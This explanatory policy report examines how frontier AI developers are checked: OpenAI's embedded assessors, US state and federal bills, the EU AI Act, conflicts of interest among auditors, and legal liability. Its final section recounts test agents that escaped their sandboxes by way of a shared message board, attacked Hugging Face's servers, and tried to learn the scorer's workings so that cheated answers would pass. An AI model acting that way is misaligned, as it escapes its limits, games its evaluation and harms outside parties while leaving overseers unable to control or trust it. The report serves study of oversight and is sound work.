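The Waymo order was a response to near misses that other people helped the DMV notice. Police were at the scene of one, and Kelety reports that a video of it circulated widely. Lansing (2026) argues in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* that AI agents escape the kind of oversight that physical products receive, partly because they act across borders in a digital space. Their actions are also harder to see. A construction crew knows when a car drives through its cones, but an agent's attempt to enter a server may leave no trace outside the developer's logs. An AI regulator would therefore need access to those logs before it could act as the DMV did.

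## Who checks AI systems today, and on what authority?

The European Commission can require a company to take an AI model off the market, much as California's DMV ordered Waymo's cars off the freeways. No American law on frontier AI gives an official that power. Outsiders in the United States mostly check what developers agree to show them, although some states have begun to require more and Congress is considering a bill that would go further.

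### Following a policy and having a good one

Suppose Larch's developer promises to review 1% of the tasks Larch does for customers. An auditor checks the records, finds that staff reviewed 1.2%, and reports that the developer kept its promise.

But the promise may be too weak. If a criminal uses Larch for five tasks, and staff choose tasks at random, the chance that they review none of the five is

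(1 − 0.012)⁵ ≈ 0.94.

The developer would miss this criminal 94% of the time and still comply with its policy. To call the policy inadequate, a checker has to judge how many criminals a developer may reasonably miss, and can't work that out from the company's records. Checking whether the developer complied is much easier, and the American laws passed so far mostly go no further than that.

### The assessors inside OpenAI

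OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce test AI models, while Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside a model as it works. Their tasks and access differ a good deal:

| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff |
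| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, probably, test its monitors again | Copies of the model from different stages, records of its behaviour, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and gaming of scores | Six weeks on site, with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
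| Goodfire | Analyse the insides of models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, which nobody has defined |

Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz, who quotes the terms on thezvi, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but outsiders checking OpenAI's claims will learn more from the other three.

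In September, Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but says they do not meet that promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, makes the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with people on an approved list. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

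OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also conceded that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed in October. METR had said assessors should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same question.

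These limits make the agreements better suited to checking OpenAI's models than the company's conduct. Apollo can study the training data to investigate whether training rewarded sabotage, and staff messages would add little. But messages and unplanned conversations would be some of the best evidence on whether managers knew that a monitor had failed and carried on anyway.

### What the assessors may publish

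METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR said so at the top of the report, but readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI had asked for changes.

Apollo has better terms. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how any removal affects its conclusions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw, because an early report would help attackers find it.

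The rule for conversations is stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from a gap in the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but not that the monitor had been off.

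### Too little time

METR and Redwood Research had very little time on site when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI gave their three researchers two days at first, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If all three researchers had spent eight hours a day reading them for six days, they would have had about seven seconds for each item.

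So they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these agents have much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More time would help, but a company that runs thousands of agents will always produce more records than a small team can read. Assessors will therefore need AI tools they can trust, or a good way of choosing which records to read themselves.

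Funding also limits the work. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, so it has to pay its staff with money from elsewhere. Companies do give METR access to their models and free use of them, and it also uses the models for other research.

### What Anthropic's evaluators found

RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already given METR's researchers employee-level access, although Mowshowitz reports that companies still withhold some things to protect their intellectual property. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. NPR reports that the assessment raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and some people responded by calling for new regulation.

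METR had no power to stop anything at Anthropic, but it could give lawmakers information about work inside the company that they could not have obtained by testing the public product.

### An accord and two government institutes

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

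OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI cited the accord but not Altman's earlier, stronger promise. He reads this as a retreat, but hopes he is wrong and that the pilot will lead to fuller access.

Governments also test models. Britain's AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do so by agreement with developers. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with both bodies and with private laboratories, and had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model.

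Taxpayers fund both institutes, so neither depends on a developer's fees. A government may also know things about foreign attackers that no private tester does, and AISI publishes many of its results. But neither institute can force a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. When a tester depends on the company for access, its testing can be inadequate, as when AISI failed to properly test the repaired safeguards on GPT-5.5.

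### Laws already passed

The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, and if these are not enough, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The testers can ask for access to the source code as well as the model.

Developers of models with systemic risk, generally those above the Act's compute threshold, must assess and reduce that risk. The Commission can therefore judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, as well as whether it kept its promises. If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. If the developer ignores the request, the Commission can fine it €15 million or 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

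A developer can release a model without the Commission's approval, so these powers are more like the power to recall a car than the power to license a reactor. An unreleased model attacked Hugging Face, but the Commission's powers may not cover models that a company never offers to customers, because the Act's duties apply to models on the European market.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety policy, and to publish a report with each new model. In the report, they must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require them to use any. They must also report serious incidents to the state and send it regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

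*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning behind this. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Verification is the weaker part of this arrangement at present because, without compulsory audits, officials depend mainly on what companies send them and on whistleblowers, whom the law protects from retaliation. The paper also says that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

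New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers.

Illinois goes further with Senate Bill 315, which requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results. In Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026), an advocacy group that helped with the Illinois bill compares AI auditors to accounting firms and says their task is to verify that a company follows its safety protocols and the law. An Illinois auditor could therefore approve Larch's 1% review policy without deciding whether 1% was enough.

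Two more California laws concern the auditors. Senate Bill 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license independent verification organisations, and lawmakers could consider a bill in early 2027. None of these measures requires developers to hire an auditor, but they could mean that competent auditors are available when another law does require it.

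### Two checks in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would check developers' compliance separately from the adequacy of their safeguards. Any developer that trains a model above the bill's compute threshold would have to report on new models and serious incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own policy. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards were adequate. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum GreaterWrong, estimates that about five companies are in this group.

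The developer would choose and pay its auditor, but the fee could not depend on the result. The developer could stop the auditor from copying or removing documents, but the auditor would still have access to the records, staff and systems it needed. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Breaking its own policy could cost the developer up to $1 million a day for each violation.

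The licensed verifier would examine models that the developer uses internally as well as those it sells, and would report at least every six months. Its report would have to describe any serious limit on its access. If Larch's developer were in the top group, a critical report would lead to these steps:

1. On day 0, the verifier sends the report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first.
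2. By day 14, the developer tells the verifier what it will do about each recommendation.
3. By day 21, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. By day 30, the developer sends Commerce its response with the verifier's opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the original report.

If the verifier still thinks the safeguards are inadequate on day 21, it cannot stop the release, and the bill gives Commerce no general power to stop it either. Commerce could order another assessment. The US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports, could sue the developer for fines, but mainly over offences like refusing access or missing a deadline. The verifier must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce only if the danger amounts to an "imminent catastrophic risk". It then has 72 hours to make the referral, for a possible emergency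 order.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional emergency order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. These are sensible protections against misuse of a drastic power, but they make the power poorly suited to ordinary deficiencies, such as a monitor that misses too much.

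Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the idea of licensed verifiers, sees the same gap. It welcomes the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies correct weaknesses before catastrophe is imminent. The bill requires Commerce to write rules on circumstances "mandating corrective action or loss of license", which might close the gap if Commerce applies them to developers and not only to verifiers.

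| Arrangement | Who checks | What they check | Who pays | Can the checker stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's assessments | Four organisations that OpenAI chose | Particular claims about its models, tests and monitors | METR takes no fee | No |
| UK and US institutes | Government testers | Abilities and safeguards | Taxpayers | No |
| California's SB 53 | State officials | Whether the developer follows its policy | Taxpayers | No |
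| Illinois' SB 315 | An independent auditor | Whether the developer follows its policy and the law | The developer | No |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Whether the developer follows the rules and has dealt with the risk | Taxpayers | It can require withdrawal |
| FRONTIER Act audit (proposed) | An independent auditor | Whether the developer follows its policy | The developer | No |
| FRONTIER Act verification (proposed) | A licensed private verifier | Whether the safeguards are adequate | The developer | No, but Commerce can in an emergency |

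### Who should decide?

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wants the government to review the most advanced models itself. The opinion newsletter Amuse on X reports in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* (2026) that he has said audits by private firms are not enough. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body instead.

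The argument for government review is that an agency can refuse permission. It doesn't have to win a developer's business, it answers to elected officials, and it can use secret intelligence about threats. But it would have to hire people whom developers can pay far more. A government could also delay approval for a company it disliked, or rush the review of a model it wanted for itself.

Supporters of licensed private verifiers expect competition to improve testing methods. Fathom argues that AI changes too fast for Congress to write one kind of test into law. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers could develop their own tests, and the Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models that verifier had assessed turned out to be inadequately protected. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and that the developer had ignored its advice,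 which gives verifiers a good reason to put their doubts in writing.

There may not be enough qualified verifiers. Amuse on X imagines an inspection system in which only three firms qualify and each appointment takes nine months. If each firm could handle one assessment at a time, the three would finish four a year, while five developers reporting every six months would need ten. The FRONTIER Act gives Commerce 180 days to write the licensing rules but sets no deadline for the first licence. The duty to hire a verifier begins up to a year after that licence is issued, so if nobody qualifies, the duty never begins. Government review would face the same shortage, because an agency would need the same scarce experts.

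An industry body could draw on the engineers who know the newest models, and competing companies might tell it about flaws they would not want to publish. American stockbrokers fund a similar body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules, inspects its members and can expel them, under the supervision of a government agency. Without such supervision, AI companies would share an interest in rules that were easy to meet. Even with it, the founding members might choose standards that suited their existing practices.

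Private verifiers could supply the technical expertise while a public agency holds the power to refuse a release, much as California's DMV can consult outside experts on a safety case. The FRONTIER Act already provides the verifiers and sends their reports to Commerce. Congress would still have to let Commerce delay a release when a verifier finds the safeguards inadequate, even if Commerce cannot show that a catastrophe is imminent.

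### Whether state laws would survive

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The summary from Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the clause's targets. If the ban took effect as soon as the bill passed, Illinois could lose its audits up to a year before the federal ones had to start.

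Technology companies want one national set of rules. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, Broadband Breakfast reports. The association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate depends on the association's assumptions about how quickly people would adopt AI, and it covers state AI laws in general, only a few of which concern catastrophic risk.

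On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would replace the ban with a federal minimum. States could keep or pass stricter laws, and the federal law would override only weaker ones. The change would let Illinois or California add something that Congress had left out, such as a power to delay a release. It would also leave developers with more than one set of rules, which the industry hoped to avoid.

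According to a Politico report described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the revision would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. If this Congress does not pass the bill, it will lapse in January 2027 and she would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, but they would need Republican votes to override a presidential veto.

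## Can a checker be independent of the company it checks?

Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor's fee could not depend on its findings. But a developer that disliked a report could hire someone else the next year, so the auditor would still have a reason to be kind. Leniency pays if

F × n > q × L,

where F is the yearly fee, n is the number of years of business that a harsh report would cost, q is the chance that somebody exposes a lenient report, and L is what the auditor would then lose. Suppose Larch's developer pays $2 million a year and would otherwise stay for five years. If exposure would cost the auditor $50 million but has only a 5% chance of happening, a lenient auditor accepts an expected loss of $2.5 million to protect $10 million.

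A verifier hired by the developer it checks has a conflict of interest, and Weil (2026) objects to current plans for licensed verifiers on these grounds in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. A verifier with no ties to the company avoids this conflict but may be able to examine only the public product. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, sorted hundreds of assessment methods by scope and independence. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) concludes that each approach involves a trade-off between access and credibility.

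### An experiment with polluting factories

The best evidence on how much the conflict matters comes from Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have needed a yearly environmental audit, and they used to choose and pay the auditor themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change this for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories. The new system had four parts:

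- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000, which was less than a proper audit usually cost.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

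Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke. When the college engineers measured the same chimneys, 59% of their readings were over the limit. The auditors had put 73% of factories at 75% to 100% of the limit, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

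The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more pollution where they were randomly assigned and centrally paid. So the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the four economists' research network, J-PAL, puts the fall at 28%. Most of it came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for large violations. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very high readings and falls to 0.11 if they are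 capped, although other measurements at the same factories suggest that those readings were genuine.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. In 2015 the regulator extended random assignment of auditors across the state, using software that gives officials and auditors no say in the assignments.

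The Gujarat result applies only partly to AI, for two reasons. First, a second engineer can check a pollution reading by measuring again, but even an honest AI evaluator may miss a dangerous ability. Second, the regulator in Gujarat could act on a report of high pollution. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the factories had their water or electricity cut off at least once. A more honest report on an AI model might change much less if nobody could delay the model's release.

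### Boeing, Enron and PIP

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf. They know the aircraft better than most officials, but Boeing pays them. On the 737 MAX, a faulty reading from one sensor could make new software push the nose down. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Congressional investigators later disclosed a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents with this approval authority perceived potential undue pressure.

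A law Congress passed in 2020 requires the FAA to approve the Boeing employees who do this work and bars Boeing's managers from interfering with them. An expert panel found in 2024 that Boeing had made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs. The reform let the FAA keep using the employees' knowledge, but Boeing still paid their salaries.

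Arthur Andersen was the outside auditor of the energy company Enron, but it also sold Enron other services. In 2000 it earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work. When one of Andersen's accounting specialists objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from the account. Enron collapsed in 2001, and Andersen soon followed. The possible loss, L in the formula for leniency, was the entire firm, and even that did not keep Andersen strict. One likely reason is that the partners who looked after Enron gained directly from keeping the client, while the risk fell on everyone at Andersen.

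The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, but companies still pay their auditors. The act also created a nonprofit board that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former heads of the US securities regulator wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it.

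The third case is about what an inspector looks at. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP filled many implants with cheap industrial silicone, and hundreds of thousands of women received the company's implants. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, so PIP's staff could hide the industrial silicone. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010.

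Patients then sued the certifier. In 2017 the European Union's highest court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if they saw evidence that a device might break the rules. The court left the conditions for liability to national law. Germany's highest civil court rejected one patient's claim that year, but ruled in 2020 that a certifier could in principle owe patients damages. In 2021 a Paris appeal court held TÜV Rheinland negligent. The company maintained that it had followed the rules and that PIP had deceived it.

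European law now requires certifiers of such devices to visit the manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years. The manufacturer still chooses and pays the certifier, so the reform does more to improve inspections than to improve the certifier's incentives.

### A small profession

In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked in Gujarat, and more of them volunteered for the new system than it needed. AI has only a handful of comparable evaluators. According to Krywko, Maurice Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role for which it has no expert. Most people with that expertise work for developers.

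Hiring former employees of AI developers brings expertise but also conflicts of interest. Miles Brundage, who founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), previously led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams (MINT Lab, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). His experience is useful to an organisation that promotes auditing, and AVERI's support for Illinois' mandatory audits does not suggest leniency towards developers. But *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that former employees may still hold shares in a developer, which they cannot yet sell. Evaluators may also hope for a job at a company they are judging. Rules on shareholdings and a waiting period before evaluators can join such a company would help, but they would also make it harder to recruit from a small pool of experts.

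Evaluators who refuse payment can still feel pressure to please a developer because they depend on it for access. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research said they worried about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that this worry affected their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting their report. They also stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. Their openness about the worry helps readers weigh the report.

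Staff at a developer may also be reluctant to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would make it hard for evaluators to learn much from them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

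### Who decides what evaluators publish?

In September 2026, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Citing two people familiar with the talks, Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's position appeared to have changed in some of the talks.

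Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. The agreements OpenAI announced in November contain much the same terms.

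The companies reasonably worry that an evaluator might pass trade secrets to a rival, but a trade secret can also be evidence. If Larch's developer had found a cheap training method that made the model harder to monitor, an evaluator could hardly explain the danger without mentioning the method. In a Financial Express opinion article, a start-up investor and corporate adviser suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise should decide what to withhold. The public version would still include the evaluator's conclusion and any serious disagreement. This would be fairer than letting either side decide, though the reviewer would need to be independent too.

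Another measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect developers' secrets, but an evaluator with only one client has more to lose by offending it. The rule would also worsen the shortage of qualified evaluators.

### Capture and competition

A checker is captured when it comes to serve the interests of the industry it checks, which can happen without any money being involved. Chiodo told Krywko that evaluators who get a desk and go to staff drinks find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Yet he also says that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are no more use to them than none. Evaluators therefore need the kind of contact with staff that is most likely to win them over.

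The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) is worried about the whole market for AI assurance. *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a September paper co-written by Bogen that warns of capture and of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from new competitors. It also says that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk and may miss harm to civil rights. Bogen, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, also argues that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour without other tools.

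Supporters of licensed competition think good rules can prevent capture. Fathom says the FRONTIER Act would hold developers and verifiers to one public standard, and that a verifier could lose its licence for poor work. Fathom also says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no corporate donations. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue that governments struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones, and that letting industry set the standards leaves decisions about values to people voters cannot remove. They propose licensed private regulators to solve both problems. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such regulators would oversee.

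Gujarat's old system shows how this kind of competition can fail. The auditors were certified, they competed, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But factories were the customers, and many of them wanted a cheap report showing compliance. Competition pushed the price of an audit below the cost of taking the measurements. The threat of losing a licence works only if somebody regularly checks the verifier's work, because it could take decades for a catastrophe to expose a bad verifier. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* accepts that private governance has needed public supervision in other fields.

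Companies that already sell assurance have a stake in the rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the White House accord does not define who may assess a developer or what independence requires. She wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose conflicts of interest and have their work reviewed by outsiders. These requests are sensible, but her firm, Schellman, provides accredited AI assurance and would probably gain customers if they were adopted.

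### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence from elsewhere | Difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The developer cannot choose or dismiss its verifier | Part of the successful package in Gujarat | There are few qualified verifiers to draw from |
| Pooled fees | The verifier's income does not depend on one developer's goodwill | Part of the same package | Somebody has to set a fee that covers months of expert work |
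| Rotation | Long relationships end | Gujarat already had a three-year limit, and auditors still misreported | Each new team has to learn the developer's systems |
| A public overseer of verifiers | Somebody checks the checker and can punish it | Repeat measurements in Gujarat; the US accounting board | The overseer needs scarce experts of its own |
| State testing | The tester has no commercial client | Britain's AISI has found serious weaknesses in models | Governments can be short of money and have interests of their own |

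Rotation looks weakest by itself, because a verifier that expects to leave one developer still wants a reputation for leniency with the next. Random assignment addresses that incentive directly. In the earlier example, a 20% chance of exposure would only make the auditor's expected loss from leniency equal to its gain, at $10 million each. If the developer could not take its business away, the auditor would have almost nothing to gain from leniency. Verifiers would still have to be barred from selling the developer other services, or leniency could win them that business, as it did for Andersen.

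The largest developers could afford to fund a pool that pays for independent assessments. Suppose the roughly five developers in the FRONTIER Act's top group each needed two assessments a year, at $5 million per assessment. The pool would cost $50 million a year, or $10 million per developer. To be in that group, a developer must have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so its share would be at most 0.3% of its average yearly AI spending. By comparison, *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the American think tank Third Way, puts the budget of CAISI, the government's own testing centre, at $15 million and calls it too small to assess models systematically.

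A public overseer could repeat two of those ten assessments, chosen at random. A verifier that did four of the ten would have a two-in-three chance of having at least one repeated. The overseer could rerun the reported tests if the developer had kept a copy of the model version that the verifier tested. It should punish verifiers for false or missing facts, not for differences of opinion about whether safeguards are adequate.

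None of this would help a verifier if the developer could withdraw its access. In Gujarat, a factory that refused its audit risked closure. A legal right to examine an AI developer's model and records and to speak to its staff would let a verifier write a harsh report without fear of losing access.

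## Who is legally responsible when the boundary is crossed?

An evaluator sees only what a developer agrees to show. In a lawsuit, a judge can order the company to hand over its records and make its staff answer questions under oath, so a court may learn things that no verifier has. The court also decides who pays for the harm. That decision is harder with AI agents, because they can injure strangers without anyone telling them to. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good case for working through the law because OpenAI and outside investigators have published so much about it.

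### What happened in July

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately, in sandboxes without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents that were stuck, mostly on those tasks, left messages for one another in a shared software store and found a way through it to the internet. They then ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data.

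*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research found. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were trying to get past.

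Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's alert went off on 19 July, about six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. OpenAI says it connected its agents to the attack the next day, while California's attorney general says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. The two accounts may describe the same conversation. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave in August, OpenAI had already investigated suspicious activity when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details. It then learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that its own agents were the attackers.

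The intruders accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models, data or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents also used four accounts on other services without permission. Nobody was physically hurt, which makes several legal claims harder to bring.

| Legal route | What someone must prove | Does it matter that nobody ordered the attack? |
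|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable loss | No, because the claim is about how people ran the test |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | The activity is uncommon, and very dangerous even when people take care | No |
| Escape of a dangerous thing (English law) | The company kept something exceptionally dangerous on its land, and it got out | No |
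| Product liability | A defect in a product on the market caused an injury | No |
| Public nuisance | The company's conduct unreasonably interferes with a right that the public shares | Only a little, because the state must still link the danger to the company's choices |
| Consumer deception | The company's statements were likely to mislead people | No, because people wrote the statements |
| Computer crime | Somebody intentionally or knowingly entered a computer without permission | Yes, and it may decide the case |

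### Was the test careless?

Negligence is the most natural claim for Hugging Face. California law expects everyone to take ordinary care to avoid injuring others, so OpenAI could hardly argue that it owed strangers no care. Its better argument is that California courts rarely let people recover in negligence for purely financial losses. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, the state's Supreme Court ruled that local businesses could not recover the income they lost when thousands of residents moved out.

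Hugging Face would therefore want to show damage to its property. OpenAI could cite a 2003 decision in which the same court ruled that a former employee had not injured Intel's computers by sending thousands of unwanted emails through them, because the computers worked as well as before. But those emails did not give anyone control of Intel's computers. A company can't safely keep using a server that an intruder has taken over, even if it still runs.

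American judges often decide whether a company was careless by using a rule that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Like the earlier formula for outside checks, it compares costs with expected losses. A company was careless if it left out a precaution that would have cost less than the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose monitoring the agents throughout the test would have cost $2 million and cut the chance of a $50 million break-in by ten percentage points. This would have reduced the expected loss by $5 million, so the company was careless to leave it out. If monitoring would have cut the chance by only two points, the reduction would be $1 million, and the company could reasonably have done without it.

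Some of the evidence is bad for OpenAI. One of its teams saw an agent using the message board in late May, and saw agents reach the internet when they were not supposed to. In early July, agents knocked the software store offline by overloading it. Security staff fixed a flaw and rebuilt the store, and the tests resumed, but the people in charge did not know about the message board or understand its importance. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe.

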